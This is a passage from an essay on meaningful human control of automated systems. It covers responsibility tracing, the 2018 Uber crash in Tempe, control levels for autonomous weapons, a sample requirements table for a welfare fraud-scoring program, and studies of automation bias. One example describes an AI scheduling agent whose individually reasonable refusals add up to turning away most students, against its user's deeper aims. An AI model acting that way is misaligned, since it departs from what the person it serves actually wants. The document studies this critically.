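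It matters that the same person has both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept that it is their business but overestimate the weapon. Together they know everything necessary, but there is arguably still a responsibility gap. Ordering the commanders to take responsibility would not close it, because an order would not make them able to judge whether the weapon should be deployed. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, has listed what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over.

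The tracing condition still has a weakness. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, points out that only some of the people involved need to meet the condition's two requirements. One engineer in a company of thousands might understand a product's dangers and feel responsible for them, but have no power to delay its release. That engineer would satisfy the definition if it were taken literally. This seems contrary to the definition's purpose, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards.

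### The crash in Tempe

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crossing. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed her. This was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timeline. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was approaching Herzberg at 45 miles an hour. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she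 had put her phone at the start of the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The car would cover about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds at its approach speed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the software changed its classification of Herzberg several times. *Blind Spot*, a second-hand account, adds that each change reset the tracking of her movement, so the software did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. Once the software had determined that a collision was imminent, its design ruled out emergency braking and left the response to the operator. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully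 replacing them.

Tracking plainly failed here. Nobody wanted the car to hit a pedestrian, so there is no need to decide whose reasons counted. The software did not represent the decisive fact that a person was walking into the lane, and when it did predict a collision, it did not act on the obvious reason to brake hard. According to *Blind Spot*, the developers had disabled the emergency manoeuvres because these were known to be erratic. If so, the car was responding to a human reason, but the reason to brake should have outweighed it at that moment.

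However, the system that has to track reasons includes the operator. A car with poor software could have satisfied the tracking condition with an alert person at the wheel, and this was Uber's plan, which depended on one person's continuous attention. Better software was also possible, according to Uber, which told the NTSB that its revised system would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

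The trace leads first to Vasquez. She could do almost nothing in the last second, but like the drunk driver she had made an earlier choice. The NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash, so she presumably knew what the car needed from her. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, but that in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone. This difference matters for the trace because, if her lawyers were right, her employer may have had a part in distracting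 her.

The trace also leads to Uber in other ways. The NTSB, which identifies causes but does not assign blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It also included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. As Fortune reported, Uber had cut back to a single operator per car less than five months before the crash, and the unit that ran the tests had no formal safety plan. Uber nevertheless faced no criminal charge. The case resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although Vasquez could have seen the danger by looking up, whereas the control panel at Three Mile Island misled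 the operators.

It is less clear whether anyone at Uber met the tracing condition. The NTSB found that the company did not adequately recognise the risk of complacency, which suggests that the relevant managers did not understand what they were doing. But the definition also includes people who were only in a position to understand, as the managers who removed the second operator surely were. This reading is fair to Vasquez, because it stops her superiors from using their ignorance as an excuse. It does less to protect future pedestrians, because a manager who could have understood a risk but never did is unlikely to have acted on it.

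### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons, but they deliberately leave open whether these are the reasons of operators, designers, programmers, legislators or other people. They suggest that a self-driving car should follow all the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not a driver's own interpretation of them. A car that refuses to speed when its owner is late could therefore be under meaningful human control, even though it is not doing what its owner wants.

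One person's reasons can also conflict. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. When a car steers right, the intention to leave the motorway is a proximal reason, close to the action in time and simple in content. The plan to get home safely is more distal. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system can satisfy the proximal reasons and still fail the distal ones. In its example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent manage her correspondence and appointments. The agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a full diary. By the end of the week, most of the people it has turned away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She might have approved each refusal, but she would reject the overall pattern because she cares about supervising her students.

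The research leader can revise her own instructions, but a driver and a passer-by may have no shared authority to settle a conflict between them. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, describes a practical version of tracking in which the car's behaviour should match the moral, strategic, tactical and operational reasons of relevant people. If the driver wants a smooth lane change, the car should change lanes in a way the driver finds smooth, but another motorist might prefer that it finish sooner.

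In the same study, tracking covers the reasons of people in the environment where the system operates, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven speak mainly of those who design, deploy or regulate it. Herzberg did none of these things, so on their version her interest in staying alive counted only because lawmakers and engineers were supposed to have taken it into account. This may be good enough on an Arizona street, where the law protects pedestrians, but it is less reassuring for people whom the law protects badly.

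Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a car and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept. Engineers cannot settle such a disagreement by testing. Someone has to choose which reasons the system should respond to, and the manufacturer will choose if nobody else does.

### Motives and good reasons

Veluwenkamp finds a further ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is whatever moves someone to act, which many philosophers take to be a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but not a normative one.

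Writers on meaningful human control have mostly wanted systems to track intentions, plans and similar states of mind. Veluwenkamp draws on Fischer and Ravizza to argue that this is a mistake. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, namely a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it. If responding to these were enough, the addict would be in control. But the addict cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. Guidance control must therefore concern normative reasons, and so must any account based on it.

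This is persuasive, but Veluwenkamp himself shows that it creates a problem for using tracking to find out who is responsible. Some proponents use it this way because they assume that a system is controlled by the people whose reasons it tracks. That works only if reasons belong to particular people. Some do, such as my reason to visit my mother, which you don't share. But classical utilitarians think that every moral reason is a reason to increase happiness, and everyone shares that reason equally. Suppose a car brakes because braking prevents suffering. The operator, the designer and the legislator all have this reason, so the car's response to it doesn't show which of them is in control.

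Denying that all reasons are shared in this way would mean rejecting a major family of moral theories, which would be odd to do for the sake of a design requirement. Going back to motives would mean losing the support of Fischer and Ravizza. Veluwenkamp prefers to give up the principle. Tracking would then concern only how a system should behave, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible.

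Baum and colleagues try to keep the principle by tying reasons to roles. Perhaps everyone has a reason to respect confidences, but the research leader has it as a member of her institution, and the agent responds to it as hers. They acknowledge that this limits the account to cases with a person in such a role. The account suits the research leader well, but it would not have helped much in Tempe, where the relevant reason was to avoid killing a pedestrian, and everyone from the operator to the engineers had that reason. There it is more informative to ask who knew what and when, which is a question about tracing.

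Normative reasons are also harder to measure. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with measurements of how drivers and automation behave. These methods can show whether drivers felt in control and whether the car did what they wanted, but establishing whether they wanted the right thing would take a different kind of inquiry.

### How reliable tracking must be

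Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no machine responds correctly in every possible situation, and say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A care robot, for instance, should be more responsive to signs of distress than a shop robot.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory offers little help in choosing the threshold. It holds that it can be fair to blame someone whose way of deciding leads them to act on good reasons only in some circumstances, but a car that brakes for pedestrians only in some circumstances is dangerous. The threshold for trusting a machine depends on how much risk is acceptable, so it may differ from the threshold for blaming a person. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's control gap, a risk above the acceptable level, fits this part of the problem better than guidance control does.

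The threshold also can't be a single percentage, because the program that detects snow could score 100% on photographs like those it learned from. A useful standard would also have to name the circumstances, such as people crossing the road at night with a bicycle, away from a crossing. Such circumstances are endless, so some will always remain untested. For tracking to be something people can demonstrate and verify, they can reasonably ask for no more than evidence over a stated range of circumstances and a rule against using the system outside that range. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues observed in 2021 that designers still lacked general properties to aim for in meeting the tracking and tracing conditions.

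### Control that serves bad ends

A system can meet both conditions and still do something terrible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this with the example of a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons and to the features of the battlefield that matter to her, and she understands what she is doing. They count this as meaningful human control. It leaves no responsibility gap, because she is clearly guilty.

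Their verdict is hard to reconcile with Veluwenkamp's correction. The commander has a motive for the attack but, we may suppose, no good reason for it. If tracking concerns only good reasons, the weapon does not track them and is therefore outside meaningful human control. We would then have to say that a war criminal lacks control of a weapon that does exactly what she wants.

One could accept this as a technical use of the word, since tracing would still show that she is responsible, but it would blur the practical difference between a faulty weapon and a commander who chooses the wrong targets. Engineers can repair a weapon that attacks the wrong people because it mistakes them for soldiers, whereas a more responsive weapon only makes matters worse when the commander has chosen those people.

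## Other accounts of control and how they become requirements

A council buying software could accept the tracking and tracing conditions and still not know what to ask of the supplier. Other writers have drawn up lists of conditions that are easier to check. Most of these lists come from the debate on weapons, and Crootof (2016) compares several of them in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*.

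### What the operator must know and be able to do

Horowitz and Scharre list three components of meaningful control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that they are acting lawfully. Finally, the weapon's design and testing, along with their training, allow them to control it effectively. The person with the light bulb does not meet this standard, and training would not help, because the room contains no information to use.

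The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an organisation of experts who want limits on military robots, asked for more in 2014. It wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and to be able to react to anything that has changed since they planned the attack. It also wanted them to have enough time to think about the target and the likely incidental harm, and a means of stopping the attack quickly. The fighter pilot with the distant target, whom Horowitz and Scharre count as in control, would struggle to meet this standard. To satisfy the Committee, a manufacturer might have to add a radio link for diverting the missile in flight and give the pilot a good enough picture to decide whether to use it.

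Roff and Moyes begin with technology in general. They look for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with the possibility of timely intervention, and accountability to a certain standard. Reliability includes failing gracefully. For example, a delivery robot whose camera fails should stop rather than try to get home without it.

Roff and Moyes require timely intervention, but because some systems work faster than people, they allow another system or process to intervene in a person's place, in anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-out would therefore meet this requirement. This is sensible engineering, but a cut-out responds only to dangers that its designers thought of, so it can't replace a person who might notice that the target is a school bus. Roff and Moyes also require a person to start the system while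 the information about its surroundings is still relevant.

### Control through planning

Roff and Moyes spread these elements across the periods before, during and after a weapon's use. Before use, designers and buyers have to consider where the weapon will operate, since one that is predictable in a desert may be unpredictable in a city. The weapon therefore needs to come with guidance and limits on where soldiers may use it. During use, people must control each attack. Afterwards, accountability should reach the organisations that produced the system as well as the person who used it.

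Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces choose targets, sees control as spread across people as well as time. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, reports her view that human control need not involve a direct link to the weapon, because military decision-making distributes control. *Command Responsibility* (2021) cites her warning that abstract ideas of supervision have little value if they ignore military practice. Crootof likewise observes that the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the commander who orders a particular attack and the person who carries it out may each exercise a different kind of control. A standard that mentions only the operator could require knowledge that operators have never had and leave out the planner who has it.

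Spreading control also makes it easier for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked. According to Calvert, Ekelhof recognises that soldiers have to trust their superiors and systems, but also that trusting a process is not the same as controlling it.

The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this may work for targets that planners know about and can map in advance, but not for those that appear later. Israel's Harpy NG munition can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to destroy. In that time the enemy could move a mobile radar next to a school, and commanders could no longer rely on the plan to judge whether the attack was lawful.

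### Different levels for different uses

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard of control for all weapons, but they argue that the human role in any weapon system must serve three purposes. Someone must be able to prevent disasters that the machine's own safeguards would miss. Someone must meet the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon does something that would be a war crime. And decisions that affect people's lives, bodies or property must come from a moral agent, which a machine is not.

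To get from these purposes to a particular weapon, they propose "bridge rules" in the form of if-then statements. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
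3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, and a person can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose the target, as at the first two levels, unless states agree on an exception. Only defensive systems that fire at objects, such as incoming missiles, could leave a person with just the power to override. A program might select human targets for a person to approve in a place without civilians, such as the high seas, because that person could still check whether a soldier had surrendered. They rule out full autonomy after activation unless the area and time are so limited that the operator has really chosen the target.

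The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed similar levels of control, but without this strict default. If a company invented a weapon that attacks empty vehicles, and states had no specific rule for it, Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme would require a person to choose every target until states agreed otherwise. The ICRC's proposal could allow the weapon if it was predictable and its users observed certain constraints. The stricter default seems wiser, because treaties take years to negotiate and companies need not wait for them.

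Requiring a certain level of human control can change a weapon's hardware. Britain's Brimstone missile originally searched for targets by itself within an area the operator marked. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force sought a modification that would let a person select the target with a laser.

### Which disagreements are verbal

One test of whether two accounts of control disagree is whether their supporters would accept the same machine with the same crew and rules. Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues distinguish between narrow control, which concerns one operator and one machine, and broad control, which includes design and institutions. Calvert finds much the same distinction in the terms "proximal" and "distal". A manufacturer could switch from one pair of terms to the other without changing anything it builds.

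The argument over certification is partly about words. The engineer Mary Cummings has suggested "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. She would certify machines for the tasks they do better than people, because people make mistakes when working with automation. Calvert sees no conflict, because the tracing condition can lead to the person who issued the certificate. But Amoroso and Tamburrini would usually forbid a certified weapon to fire with nobody watching. Whether the weapon needs a screen, a radio link and a trained person depends on who is right.

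### Four properties and how each could fail

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wanted to guide designers in any field, so they looked for properties that would help a system meet the tracking and tracing conditions. They let each project choose its own measurements, but for each property we can think of a test that would show that a system lacks it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues first ask for a "moral operational design domain". Car engineers already define an operational design domain, the conditions of road, weather and traffic in which a car can drive itself. Outside it, a human driver is responsible. The moral version also covers where a system ought to operate. A hammer can injure a person, but its proper use is to drive in nails. Designers should find out what matters to the people the system affects, write the domain down, and build in limits, such as the geofences that keep drones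 out of certain areas. A tester could give the system a case from outside its domain and see whether it carries on as usual. The hiring program that judges tone of voice would fail if it confidently scored an applicant with a speech impairment when its designers had meant to exclude such applicants from automatic scoring. The test covers only limits that somebody has written down, and the researchers expect moral limits to remain blurred because people disagree about them.

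People and machines also need compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge. It is dangerous if a driver thinks the car is in control while the car's software represents the driver as in control. A researcher could pause a simulated drive at random moments, ask the driver who is steering and what the car will do next, and compare the answers with the state of the software. Frequent mismatches would show that the design or the training had failed. In hiring, the applicant and the employer might mean different things by "teamwork", and the program might measure a third.

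The next property concerns the balance between ability, authority and responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take the principle from Frank Flemisch and others, and it can be written as

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A driver may have the right to take over from the car, but if the car gives no warning until the last second, the driver has authority without ability. A manager who just signs the hiring program's recommendations may be in the same position. To test this property, a tester could insert known errors into ordinary work and count how many people correct them in time. The test has to use ordinary work because a rested volunteer who expects an error would do better than a tired employee.

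Finally, there must be explicit links between what the system does and what people decided. The forward link requires that people who make decisions with moral implications know they are responsible for them. The backward link requires that others can readily trace an outcome to the human decisions behind it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition, since a responsible person might exist but be impossible to find. An auditor could check both links by picking an outcome at random, looking for the people behind it, and asking them what they had understood at the time. With good records, the auditor could identify the person responsible, but the forward link would still be missing if that person had clicked "approve" without knowing what it meant.

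Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. The properties come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

### From the user to society

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of reasons helps show whose interests a design may have missed. It runs from a driver's immediate intentions at the proximal end to society's general values, such as keeping streets safe, at the distal end. According to Calvert, distal reasons explain why a system adopts a strategy, and proximal reasons concern how it carries the strategy out. The scale orders reasons by their distance from the action, not by their importance, so it doesn't settle conflicts between them.

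Calvert arranges people and organisations in a similar way. Closest to the technology are its user and any remote supervisor. Further away are designers, manufacturers, trainers and the surroundings in which the system operates. Governments, regulators and society at large are furthest away. Calvert derives nine principles from work on weapons, driving, healthcare and related ideas of control. Besides tracking, tracing and the distinction between proximal and distal, they are:

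- considering the whole system
- evaluating systems as well as designing them
- updating them from both near and far
- involving everyone with a stake
- making clear how people and machine share control
- providing a backup in case control fails

Applying the framework takes five steps. First, designers identify the parts of the system and how far each is from the system's operation. Second, they work out who can control the system directly, and how those people or the machine could improve through experience. Third, they look for people who can influence it from a distance, such as a regulator who could force a change. Fourth, they check whether the people in each chain of control have the knowledge, ability and backup they need. Fifth, they ask whether the system's behaviour fits human intentions and values.

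The framework is useful because it shows how people might correct a system after something goes wrong. A manufacturer can change the software, a trainer can teach the user to handle a new situation, and public pressure can lead a government to change the rules. Calvert is perhaps too optimistic about experience, which may also make users worse at control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention, for example, drivers who speed when a car helps them steer. Calvert also admits that the framework captures tracking less well than tracing. The framework is illustrated with a sketch of medical diagnosis, not a trial on a working system.

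### A fraud score in a welfare office

Suppose a welfare office pays benefits to 40,000 households and buys a program that gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. Any claim that scores above 80 goes to one of twelve caseworkers, who can dismiss the flag, ask for documents or suspend the payment. The program flags 600 claims a month. The office does not let the program score claims from people who have recently left a hospital or a women's refuge, because their sudden changes of address and income can look like fraud.

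The office might turn the four properties into these requirements:

| Property | Requirement | Test | Responsible role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined domain | The program scores only the kinds of claim that the office has approved, and staff use scores only to choose claims for review. | Each quarter, staff submit 100 invented claims from excluded groups. The program must not score any of them. An auditor also checks 50 suspensions for a reason other than the score. | Head of benefits policy |
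| Compatible representations | Caseworkers know how often a high score means fraud, and the program uses the legal meaning of "fraud". | Caseworkers estimate how many of every 100 flagged claims involve fraud. At least ten of the twelve must come within 10 of the true figure. In a sample of 200 training records marked as fraud, at least 190 must contain a finding of intent. | Head of data analysis |
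| Ability and authority | Caseworkers have the whole file, 90 minutes per claim and the power to dismiss a flag alone. | Over six months, the office adds 60 innocent and 60 fraudulent invented claims to the queue. Caseworkers must judge at least 54 of each correctly. | Operations manager |
| Explicit links | Each suspension record names the caseworker, the reasons, the pass mark and the person who set it. | An outside auditor picks 50 suspensions and must identify these people within a day. They must be able to explain their decisions and whom those decisions could harm. | Director of the office |

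These thresholds are invented, and a real office would have to justify its own. A program could also get a perfect result and still be faulty. If it wrongly scored 3% of claims from excluded groups, it would have about a one in twenty chance of passing the test with 100 invented claims (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05).

The caseworkers' estimates matter because a score of 85 is easy to mistake for an 85% chance of fraud. If the true figure is 12 in 100, a caseworker who makes this mistake may treat honest people as liars. To find the true figure, the office would have to investigate a random sample of flagged claims without showing the investigators the scores. The training records matter because, if the supplier counted every overpayment as fraud, including honest mistakes, the program may have learned to find people who struggle with forms.

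The queue must contain both innocent and fraudulent invented claims, or a caseworker could pass by dismissing everything or suspending everyone. A small change elsewhere could also invalidate the result. At 600 flags a month, each caseworker has 50, or two and a half per working day, which take just under four hours to review. If somebody lowers the threshold for flagging a claim to 70 and the number of flags triples, the same work takes more than eleven hours a day. The software and the caseworkers' powers are unchanged, but the caseworkers can no longer do all the work they are responsible for.

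Naming the operations manager as responsible is fair only if she can refuse the lower pass mark or hire more staff. Similarly, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) argue in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* that the law cannot declare a person to be in control just to hold them accountable, and that the person must actually be in control by some independent standard.

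The office should not combine the four results into one score, because excellent records would not help a family whose caseworker had no time to read its file. The office could also pass every test and still miss a problem that Calvert's framework would reveal. Suppose an appeal tribunal overturns 40% of the suspensions, but its decisions go only to the claimants and the office's lawyers. The head of data analysis would never learn of these errors. The office therefore also needs to require its lawyers to send each such decision to the analysts within a week.

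### Whether the phrase is too vague to regulate with

A sceptic could say that the office's table contains all the useful content and that the phrase "meaningful human control" adds nothing to it. Crootof shows how much the phrase leaves open by imagining three states that endorse it. State X thinks a person must approve each action, State Y thinks it is enough that a person can veto actions, and State Z thinks programming the weapon is enough. If a treaty contained only the phrase, all three could claim to comply.

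At a UN expert meeting in 2015, several states called meaningful human control "too vague, subjective and unclear". Some participants feared that making it a legal criterion would introduce ambiguity into existing targeting law. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) finds that the lack of clarity limits the concept's use in lawmaking, and Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that it still has no universally accepted definition.

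Crootof thinks the vagueness may be a strength. States can often agree on a general principle before they agree on what it requires, as they did with the right to life despite disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. A flexible term can also rule out extreme uses of a new technology while leaving room for unforeseen developments. In cyber defence, for example, waiting for a person to approve every action could be dangerous. She adds that more detailed lists don't remove the vagueness, because states would then argue about what counts as "sufficient information" or "proper training". Those are better arguments to have, since the welfare office can test whether its training works but can hardly test whether control is "meaningful".

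She does want a limit, which she calls an interpretive floor. The law of war already requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and military targets, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to take feasible precautions. In her view, meaningful human control may add to these protections, but nobody should interpret it in a way that weakens them. An army could not, for instance, justify using a less accurate weapon that kills more civilians merely because a person aims it. The floor does not set a minimum amount of control, so States X, Y and Z could all respect it and still disagree about whether a person must approve each action.

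Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) answers the objection by pointing out that law already uses the concept of control. Disarmament law prohibits several weapons that lack control, and other areas of law treat control as a condition for liability or the source of a duty to prevent harm. Abbink and colleagues also find the concept in tax, company and criminal law. These examples show that a legal system can work with a broad notion of control, provided that a court or other authority specifies what it means.

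Until judges decide what "meaningful" means, the uncertainty harms the people under the system's power. A family that has lost its benefits cannot wait ten years for a ruling. A legislature could keep "meaningful" in its statute, but it should also require each office to publish its tests and thresholds, and give somebody the power to reject them.

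## How well people supervise machines in practice

A person in charge of a machine protects people only if they notice when the machine is wrong. The welfare office planned to check this by adding invented claims to its caseworkers' queue. Researchers have run similar tests in medicine, driving, recruitment and banking. In one, even very experienced radiologists made mistakes in more than half of the cases where the machine gave them a wrong answer.

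### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it produces errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. A caseworker makes an error of commission by suspending an honest family's benefits because of a high fraud score, and an error of omission by overlooking a forged payslip because the program's summary did not mention it.

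*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. A real product would be wrong much less often, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. The experiment therefore shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so in a clinic.

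Sánchez also reports a small study of omissions, in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the program missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% alone and 39% with the program. They seem to have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance. This may not be specific to machines, since another experiment found that the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert.

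People can still do better with such a program than without it. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and cut the reading work by 44%. But people may supervise poorly even when average results improve. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. One form of assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The assistance helped mainly by giving people correct answers to agree with, but a supervisor is needed to catch the wrong ones.

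### Attention and situation awareness

Supervisors also fail because they have little to do. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the system recovered more slowly than those who had worked without it. The first group had lost some situation awareness, the understanding of what is going on and what is likely to happen next.

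These are old laboratory experiments with simple tasks, but many cars now on sale put their drivers in a similar position. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road continuously. A driver who looks up and sees a hazard must first work out where other road users are, and may have only about a second to do so, as in the Tempe crash.

More accurate machines may make people less attentive. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 field study of 181 professional recruiters, argues that people have less incentive to make an effort as an algorithm improves, so they can perform worse with a better algorithm. A caseworker who has checked 500 correct outputs in a row has good evidence that checking the next one will be a waste of time, so paying less attention need not be laziness.

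### What Tesla drivers count as safe

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed 99 of 103 interviews with people in Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta programme, leaving out four because of their poor quality. They searched the transcripts for passages where drivers mentioned braking, accelerating, changing lanes or keeping in lane near words such as "safe", "comfort" or "trust". They then assessed tracking by reading these passages and judging whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

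Drivers described feeling unsafe 37 times, and in every case the car had not done what they wanted. They described feeling safe 54 times, and in 13 of those cases the car had also not done what they wanted. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could easily take over. One kept a foot near the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly, which sounds like good supervision. Others had concluded that the car was the better driver. One felt safe when the car moved into a lane the driver would not have chosen, which turned out to be faster. Although this lane change was fairly harmless, the researchers count it as a failure to track the driver's reasons.

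The interviews therefore show that feeling safe is a poor guide to whether a car is following its driver's reasons. They cannot show how often drivers overlook a danger, because people can describe only the failures they noticed. Suryana and colleagues add that their keywords may have missed relevant passages, that users of one company's test programme may differ from other drivers, and that the study did not consider other road users' reasons.

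### Control that drivers feel and control that they have

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 24 participants aged 23 to 36, recruited around Delft University of Technology, wore a virtual reality headset and steered a car along a country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic. In each of eight automated runs, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit him unless the driver intervened.

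In four of these runs, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, and the driver could feel the automation's force on it (haptic shared control). In the other four, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over completely (traded control). The same drivers supervised the automation better under shared control. They reacted faster, kept further from a collision and needed less force.

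After each run, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they had felt in control, responsible, and understood by the car. The researchers had predicted fifteen links between these ratings and behaviour, but confirmed only one: drivers whose steering conflicted more with the automation felt less understood. The car followed a recorded path and did not adapt to any driver, so a gentle steering wheel was apparently enough to make people feel understood.

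Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, contrary to the prediction. Under shared control, drivers both reacted faster and felt more in control, which counts against complacency, the natural explanation. The researchers suggest that a large, late correction may feel more like control than a small, early one. The link may also be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.014, and fifteen independent tests of links that don't exist would produce at least one p-value this low about 19% of the time (1 − 0.986^15 ≈ 0.19).

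Drivers also felt responsible under both arrangements, apparently because the researchers had told them they had to intervene. If so, an employer can make people feel responsible by telling them they are, without making them any more able to prevent an accident.

The study had few participants, who could not brake or accelerate. Each run lasted less than two minutes and contained a failure, so the study hardly tests whether someone would notice the first failure after three uneventful months. The researchers present the results as preliminary evidence for their method.

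### Recruiters and bankers who went their own way

People can also trust a machine too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance was more common.

An experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found signs of both. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.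 About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a program that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the participants about this difference.

The professionals followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without a program somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared among those advised by the fair program, while those advised by the discriminatory program discriminated against women. But participants didn't follow either program closely. Even when a program graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion,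 a reluctance to use a program's advice, and not automation bias.

That label fits the low rate of agreement, but the advice still changed which gender lost out. The participants also had a reason to follow the discriminatory program, because it predicted performance better (about 91% accuracy against 85%, though the researchers did not check this on a separate test set). Choosing someone who is good at sums to earn a few euros is also very different from making a real hiring decision.

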